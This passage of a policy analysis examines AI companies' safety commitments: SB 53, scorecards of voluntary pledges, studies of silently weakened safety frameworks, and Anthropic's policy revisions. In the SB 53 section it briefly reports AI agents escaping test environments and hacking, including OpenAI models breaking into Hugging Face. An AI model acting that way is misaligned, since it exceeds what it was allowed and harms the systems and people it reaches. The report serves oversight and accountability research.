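The state's choice of laws makes sense given the remedies it wants. Attorney General Rob Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, while the penalty clause in SB 53 provides only for fines. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which is similar to a violation of SB 53. But that act applies to a company's framework for catastrophic risks, which may not include OpenAI's internal rules for test environments.

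The suit also shows how little information SB 53 guarantees the state. Bonta's office had to use subpoenas to ask about the escapes. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that, according to the office, OpenAI sent publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If SB 53 had counted such escapes as incidents, OpenAI would have had to report each one to the state within 15 days.

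Private plaintiffs have also cited SB 53 in the separate court case, to argue that a model's autonomy is no defence. They can't collect the act's penalties, but if a judge accepts their argument, SB 53 could help people win damages under other laws, and those damages aren't capped at $1 million as the act's penalties are. Congress could end all of this by overriding state law, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

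## How do companies score against their commitments?

SB 53 and the EU code are too new to have much of a track record, but AI companies have been making voluntary promises to governments since 2023. Several groups of researchers have scored the companies on what they published. The average company gets little more than half the available points on the most generous test and far less on the strictest. These scores are harder to interpret than they look because they mostly measure what a company has put in writing.

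### The White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check of the 2023 White House commitments. It covers the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on all of them. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024.

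As part of their promise to protect model weights, companies agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it. To earn the point for this indicator, a company had to state publicly that it restricts access to the weights in particular, not just to its code or data. OpenAI had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights, so it scored 1. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned tools for managing access but didn't specify that they covered the weights, so Anthropic scored 0. Anthropic probably does restrict who can copy its models, but the score depends only on what a company has stated publicly.

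Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. Even if they had assigned points at random, at the same rate as in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then settled the 117 disagreements, many of which arose because the commitments were vague. The team published a reason for every final score, so anyone can dispute a score.

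The companies' average score was 53.3%, although the figure in the journal's summary is 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, but it had signed the commitments only about five months before the cut-off date.

All 16 companies told the public what their models can do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed their models for all the risks on the White House list, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but many of them got the marks by default because they had no model that makes sound or pictures. The watermarking commitment has four indicators, so such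 a company started with 13.3%, equal to Apple's total score.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The average score is 17% in the summary, with 11 companies at zero, but 22.9% in the results section. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir gets full marks by default in the detailed scores because it doesn't build frontier models, but the average comes to 17% only if it gets zero.

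### Did the first companies to sign do better?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's usual business practices were already closer to the commitments.

The date of signing may have little to do with the gap in scores between early and later signatories. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7%, below the later group's average.

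Companies also earned points directly for belonging to the forum, because the scorers accepted membership as evidence that a company shares information about risks. That affects at most two of the 30 indicators, so it explains at most about 7 points of a 24-point gap. Much of the rest probably reflects the kinds of company in each group. Most of the early signatories were building frontier models, while the later ones included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, for which some of the promises made little sense.

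### Who published a framework after Seoul?

Anyone can check whether each company kept one of its Seoul commitments, which was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reported that four companies had a framework and another 13 had promised one.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had kept the promise. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. Six signatories had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). IBM and Samsung, which bring the total to 20 signatories, appear on neither list.

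Some companies missed the February 2025 deadline, and the Seoul text set no penalty for doing so. xAI had only a draft by then and published the final version of its framework that August. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish full frameworks.

Still, the number of companies with a framework had tripled since September 2024. The Seoul deadline probably explains part of the increase, though developers also knew that European rules were on the way.

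### What do the frameworks promise?

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI also graded the content of the twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and decides who is responsible. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it covered a checklist.

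One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons or a sum of money lost to cyberattacks. Most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. The graders also gave fewer marks for "we may consider" than for "we will".

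Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so the scores are not comparable to exam marks. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Comparing the companies with each other is fairer. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median score. At least one company has already put each of those answers in writing, so the others would find it hard to argue that it can't be done.

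| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies fall furthest short on responsibility and checking, where they could borrow practices from banks and airlines. Seven of the twelve frameworks don't mention internal audits, and none promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. In risk analysis, however, even the best answers are weak, because nobody has yet found a good way to measure the risk from a frontier model or to state how much is acceptable.

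On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Some of these top-scoring commitments may have been easy to make, because a company with less capable models can promise strict precautions that it may never have to take. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, partly because it promised an external audit every year. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as disclosed in the study.

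The scores for Anthropic describe version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

### Two broader scorecards

Stanford researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after they release a model. The 13 companies fell into three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15 points, with IBM scoring highest (Stanford University, 2025). Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*).

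Part of the fall comes from changes to the test. The 2025 edition used new indicators and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Fewer companies also took part. In 2024 all 14 developers prepared reports on their own models and, in doing so, disclosed new information on an average of 16 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports. The index's staff had to prepare the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. If each of those six lost 16 points by not taking part, that would lower the average by about 7 points, over a third of the fall. But a company that won't report on its flagship model has also become less transparent in practice.

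Customers may influence transparency more than promises do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. That fits Christmann and Taylor's finding that Chinese firms complied with standards more fully when their customers monitored them.

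The *AI Safety Index* is broader than the other studies and relies more on opinion. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence from public documents and a questionnaire on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators as a guide.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic also had the best grade for its safety framework, a B-. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary shows that no company did better than D+ in "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

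The experts found that several developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. They also criticised four leading companies for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

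Readers can't trace how these grades were reached, as they can with the scores for the White House promises or the frameworks. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders don't know how much the seven disagreed. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53. She has relevant expertise, but she also has a position in the debate over whether voluntary promises are enough.

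### Do the rankings agree?

The table includes companies that appear in at least two of the three studies that deal most directly with safety.

| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Content of framework, 2025 | Place among nine in the *AI Safety Index*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2nd |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1st |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 3rd |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
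| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4th |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 7th |

The companies rank in much the same order in each column, with Anthropic and OpenAI always in the top two places, but their scores vary widely between columns. Anthropic gets 80% for one set of promises and 34% for another, so a headline about a company's "safety score" means very little without an explanation of what the graders were looking for.

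Whether Meta or Google DeepMind scores higher depends on the scoring method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes specific ways someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They note that another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Scorecards like AI Lab Watch also count factors such as safety research, which a framework doesn't have to mention.

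IBM, the oddest case, came first for transparency but scored only 53% on the White House commitments and is not on the list of companies with a Seoul framework. A company can disclose a lot about its training data without having a plan for a model that helps someone make a weapon.

### What do the scores miss?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is uncertain how effective company safety frameworks are. In November 2025, independent experts warned that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed, in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*. None of the scorecards can remove that uncertainty, because the graders saw very little of what happens inside the companies.

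Companies can fairly complain about how the studies score practices they don't disclose. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only one of the eight White House promises, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well also has a good reason not to publish details that could help thieves. But each point for protecting weights went to at least one company, so it must be possible to disclose something without helping a thief.

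Companies also interpret their promises more generously than the graders do. Meta, for example, counted publishing details of its models' abilities and limits as keeping its promise to share information. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information beyond what was already public. The White House text supports either reading.

Companies don't always keep the promises they publish. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks at face value, and they point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although the company promised in its framework to share them. A good score for past disclosures also doesn't guarantee safe conduct later. OpenAI had the best score on the White House promises, but its models broke into Hugging Face 19 months after the period the score covers.

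Vague promises affect scores differently in the two studies. The White House commitments included work on "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to reward any constructive step, because the text gave no standard for judging a company's conduct as a whole. In the grading of frameworks, vague wording lowered a company's score, so a company would do best on both tests by making vague promises to governments and precise ones in its own framework.

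Defenders of voluntary commitments think low scores are no reason to give up on them. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the 2023 promises were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. On this view, officials can use a low score, such as the 17% for protecting weights, to see which promise to rewrite. Wang and colleagues suggest wording each promise precisely, fitting it to the kind of company that makes it, and requiring the company to publish evidence that it has kept it. Auditors under the 2026 accord don't have to publish their findings, so the next researchers to grade the companies may also lack public evidence.

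These studies couldn't show what the promises achieved even with perfect information about the signatories, because none has a comparison group of similar companies that promised nothing. King and Lenox had such a group for the chemical industry, but almost every leading Western AI developer has signed something. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not make the Seoul commitments, but they are a poor comparison because they work under Chinese rules. The *AI Safety Index* ranks Alibaba above Mistral, which did sign at Seoul, but comparing two companies from different countries can't show whether the commitments made a difference.

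The studies also lack scores from before the companies made their promises. OpenAI was already doing some of the things on the White House list before it signed, so it would probably have earned part of its 83% anyway. A year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review found more red-teaming and more watermarks. But according to the summary in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, it was not clear what the commitments themselves had changed.

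## Do the promises stay the same over time?

Companies can rewrite their safety frameworks, so each score applies to only one version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the frameworks across versions. When developers significantly changed an existing promise, they usually weakened it, and readers often couldn't tell this from the developer's own explanation.

### Counting the changes

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with what each developer had published about its revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments, including new ones, across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven.

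Zhu called a change material if it altered what a promise covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company commits itself, what it discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" counts as material, unlike correcting a spelling mistake.

Zhu then read the developer's account of each revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was announced if that account alone would tell a reader what had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the promise, or a recognisable group of promises, but not the direction. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

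- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company changes ten promises. It explains four of the changes, says only that it has "adjusted" three more promises, and doesn't mention the last three. The strict rate counts all six unexplained changes, so it is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the three unmentioned changes, so it is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

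The real figures were close to that. Developers published an account for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

Some of the unclear changes were important. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version of its framework compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number, while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The second version of its framework left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this.

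Other companies were more open. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft disclosed that it was adjusting how often it reviews its framework "to align with regulatory obligations", but not that the interval had doubled from six months to twelve. If that explanation is accurate, a legal minimum led the company to do less than it had voluntarily promised.

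Long explanations were not always clear. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the strict rate was still 67%. Google DeepMind had the lowest rate, 48%, with a list of 358 words. The surest way to show changes is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Because a redline doesn't show which edits weaken a promise, Zhu wants the law to make developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy.

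### Which way the promises moved

Across all twelve pairs, developers made 306 material changes to existing promises. In 75% of those changes, they weakened the promise, removed it or moved it to another document. They also added 173 promises. If these count as improvements, the share of changes for the worse falls to just under half. But a new promise doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one, and 57 of the additions came from a single revision by Meta.

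Zhu also found that developers were less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but they described the weakenings they did mention less clearly.

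That distinction between announced and partially announced changes was also the hardest to apply. Claude models coded the texts first. Zhu, who had written the rules and proposed the hypothesis, then settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded the texts independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed with Zhu's final codes on whether a change was material, but their agreement on the clarity of the developer's announcement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

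The lenient rate is particularly sensitive to how changes are classified. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Splitting a promise into several parts can also raise the rate. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single promises, the strict rate fell to 49%.

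Nobody has made the same measurement for other rulebooks, so 64% may be normal. The figure also isn't evidence of concealment. Zhu points out that the people who write a changelog may describe the themes they saw in a revision and overlook individual promises that changed. A reader who relies on the changelog will still miss those changes.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's version 3.0 contained 86 material changes, more than any other revision in the study. The company dropped its pause commitment, its promise to delete the weights of a model it couldn't secure, and the rule that a fourfold rise in effective compute triggers a full assessment. It also dropped its promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no threshold yet, and didn't mention this in the announcement.

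Anthropic had once tied each threshold to safeguards that it had to provide itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps that division:

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
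|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and propose policies to governments | Show the same for well-funded teams, probably with the second-highest of RAND's five security levels |
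| Sabotage important work that people trust it to do | Publish its assessment of the risk | Show that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test the model's goals | Show that even state-backed teams and the company's own executives could not misuse the model catastrophically |

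The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises grows with the danger. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. For a model that automates research, it promises to work on better security but does not promise to reach a particular level before going ahead.

Anthropic kept much of the old management structure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decisions, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures.

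The rewrite also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Under version 2.2, the executives only had to inform both bodies of their decisions.

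Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and report whether it meets them. It had met at least three by October 2026. One was to launch a set of security research projects, which is much easier than achieving the security they are meant to produce. A harder goal was to find ways past its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal almost three months early, by its own assessment.

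Anthropic must arrange an external review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit, has reviewed parts of both reports so far. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, a finding that the yearly check on procedures could not have produced.

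### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic based the rewritten policy on a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI develops. The careful company would also lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

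Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure and defined its highest safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Moving the demanding standards into a list of recommendations at least lets readers see how far the company falls short of them, and the company must discuss those gaps in its Risk Reports.

The argument is weakest on what a pause would achieve. A company that stops can publish its evidence and put pressure on governments and rivals. Anthropic originally hoped its thresholds would do this, but it now thinks its test results are too ambiguous to persuade anyone. It also prefers rules that would slow everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law with speed limits on AI that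 improves itself.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. It described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, but Zhu separately counted four weakened promises and one new promise among them. In the same version, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, though a company has that freedom even without a policy.

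Version 3.2 was stricter. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers.

Version 3.3 made one part of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons easier to meet and another part harder. In version 3.0, the weapons had to threaten damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while comparable damage is now enough. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, where before it only had to help a team significantly. According to the changelog, the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern", but readers can't tell from this whether more or fewer models will cross the threshold.

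In version 3.4, Anthropic agreed to disclose where it has removed material from a public Risk Report. It also narrowed its promise to share the complete report with employees, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic still listed this version as current on December 2, 2026.

The policy's text has not changed since July, but the company's position under it has. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told US financial regulators on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected acceleration across the company as well as the ability of a single model. But the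 policy requires an external review only if a model has crossed the threshold or the Trust asks for one, so it is unclear whether the November decision triggers a review.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics say that Anthropic broke a promise, or came close, when it changed its safety policy. The *AI Safety Index* criticised Anthropic and three other companies for weakening their promises to pause, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Anthropic's change among the industry's retreats. The old text supports the critics, because an ordinary reader would take it as a firm promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

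Anthropic's defenders can point to the footnote about less careful rivals, which led Williams and Freund to call the old promises conditional. Williams and Freund largely accepted the case against slowing down alone, but noted that the rewritten policy covers fewer risks.

The footnote doesn't fully answer the critics, because it applied only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic didn't claim in February that this had happened. It removed the main promise in advance instead of relying on the exception.

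There is also no evidence that Anthropic trained or released a model that the old text would have forbidden. It withdrew the promise openly, and the policy had always allowed amendments. But anyone who counted on the promise can no longer do so. The change therefore shows that a voluntary pause commitment offers little protection against a danger that is still several years away, because the company can withdraw the commitment before the danger arrives without violating it.

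Zhu dates the first weakening to October 2024, when Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". That reading is too harsh, because version 2.2 still contained a specific promise to pause training until security caught up. The loss of the promise also didn't prevent a pause. In November 2026, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

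### Safeguards that depend on rivals

All three leading developers now have clauses that take their rivals' conduct into account. Zhu's examples include a clause that Google DeepMind added in September 2025.

| Framework | Situation | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent protection | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
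| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, but must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Rivals' models already pose some of the same risk | May consider how much risk its own model adds when it decides whether to release it |
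| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a model past the automated-research threshold | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All rivals with such a model, or close to one, have strong safeguards | Must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |

Anthropic's old and new clauses differ most when the company does not know how careful its rivals are. Under version 2.2, it had to keep its safeguards unless it found that a rival was careless. Under version 3.4, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so it may continue when it has neither. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and will have to use its judgement.

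The new clauses also don't cover the most dangerous kind of race, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to. In the two-developer game, a company that expects its rival to cut corners cuts corners too.

OpenAI's clause requires its safeguards to stay more protective than a rival's, so the minimum depends on the rival. Suppose OpenAI's protection scores 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with a score of 3. OpenAI could lower its own protection to 4, as long as it judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. That judgement becomes easier to make as the rival becomes more dangerous, because the harm OpenAI might add looks small beside the harm already possible. Google DeepMind's comparison creates the same problem, since each developer can truthfully argue that it adds little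 risk even when developers together add a lot.

Such clauses can still do some good if companies can verify one another's safeguards. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals gives those rivals a reason to prove how careful they are, since convincing evidence would oblige Anthropic to match their safeguards. At present, though, Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

### Learning from experience or avoiding a cost?

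A good framework has to change, so a count of weakened promises can't tell whether a company is learning or escaping. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify any threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, and would like them to honour it anyway. Several kinds of evidence could separate the two motives:

| Evidence | Suggests learning | Suggests avoiding a cost |
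|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change follows a failed test or safeguard | The change comes just before the old rule would have become expensive |
| Direction | Some rules become stricter and others looser | Nearly all become looser |
| Replacement | A new rule does the same job better | There is no new rule, or only a goal |
| Outside opinion | Experts who see the private evidence agree | Only the company has seen the evidence |

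In 2024 Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late, and then extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said that the delay had produced better tests and that short intervals forced teams to rush. This is plausible, but the new rule also reduced the work, and a three-day delay doesn't by itself justify adding three months. A comparison of rushed and unhurried tests on the same model would have been better evidence.

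The timing of a May 2025 change looks worse. In the same month that Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it reduced the kinds of disloyal employee that its ASL-3 Security Standard had to protect against. It argued that criminals were more likely to get weapons advice through a widely shared jailbreak than through stolen model weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument may be right, but the changelog cites no new experiment or incident to support it, and Anthropic could have made the same case when it wrote the standard the previous October.

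Since version 3.1 of its safety framework, Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated research as a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If models normally become 9 times better in a year, measured in effective compute, a doubled pace would make them 81 times better (9 × 9), which is two years' progress in one. In July 2026 the company added a requirement that progress actually speed up. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace, but AI systems doing research kept it at its old level. The pace would be twice what people could have managed without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

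That revision took effect on July 8. In its August Risk Report, which had a cut-off date one week later, Anthropic said progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic thought it more likely that they had not.

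Anthropic narrowed the definition when it was close to the threshold, which invites suspicion that it did so simply to avoid crossing it. Three facts count against that explanation. Anthropic gave METR the private figures that made the suspicion possible, and four months later it declared that it had met the narrower definition. It also had less reason to avoid the threshold, because under version 3.4 crossing it no longer triggers an automatic pause.

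Anthropic gave two reasons for rewriting its safety framework in February. Its tests had been less conclusive than it expected, and it worried that meeting the highest standards alone would put it at a disadvantage. If the second reason is really about competition, Anthropic should become stricter when its rivals do, or when it has a clear lead.

The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, could be a first test. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or expects one imminently, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, its policy requires it to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it concludes that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers, it must publish its comparison with those rivals. Outsiders could then check whether its view of them is realistic, unless it removes the evidence from the public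 version.

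## Has a commitment changed what a company did?

Individual decisions are better evidence than wording of whether a commitment matters, especially decisions in which a developer gave up something it wanted. A company can ignore a promise for years without changing its wording, or follow one faithfully and then drop it.

Even then, the company might have decided the same way without any promise. Before crediting a commitment with a decision, it is worth asking:

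1. Did the commitment come first, and did it call for what the company did?
2. Was the act costly? Companies do cheap and popular things anyway.
3. Did companies without the commitment do the same?
4. Could a law, the fear of a lawsuit or commercial interest explain it?

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The commitment came earlier, because the company had described ASL-3 in September 2023. In October 2024 it also published what it called non-binding plans for meeting the standard. For example, more than one person would have to authorise access to the model weights, and the company would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

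The policy also called for this step. Anthropic had not shown that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it couldn't rule this out, and under version 2.2 that doubt was a reason to apply the stronger safeguards. A company without such a rule could have released the model with ordinary safeguards and waited for clearer results, which might not have come until the model was out of date. Anthropic would probably have built some filters anyway, but the rule plausibly determined when it turned them on.

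The safeguards take staff time and have lost the company some goodwill. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological filters are and that rivals sometimes use the strictness as a selling point against it. He also says the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, though outsiders can't check how serious those attempts were.

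Comparison with other companies doesn't help much in judging whether a commitment changed what a company did. Several developers added similar protection in 2025 for the same reason, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks with similar thresholds. They may all have been keeping their promises or responding to the same fear of a disaster.

Legal duties are an unlikely explanation. California had not yet passed SB 53, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August, though developers knew they were coming. Fear of a lawsuit or a scandal could have contributed. That same month, Anthropic also narrowed the types of disloyal employees its security had to stop, so it kept the expensive part of the promise but made another part easier to meet.

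### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company first had them in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei says the company was waiting for stronger cyber safeguards and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

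The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't seem to have required this. Version 2.2 set no threshold for cyberattacks, and the version that replaced it that month doesn't mention cyber operations, as Williams and Freund noted. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with SB 53 does cover them, but the law doesn't require a company to hold back a dangerous model.

So Anthropic made one of its costliest safety decisions on a subject its voluntary policy didn't cover. The simplest explanation is that its managers thought a general release was too dangerous. Two years under the policy may also have taught staff to expect the company to hold back a model until its safeguards were ready. That would be an effect of the policy, but outsiders can't measure it.

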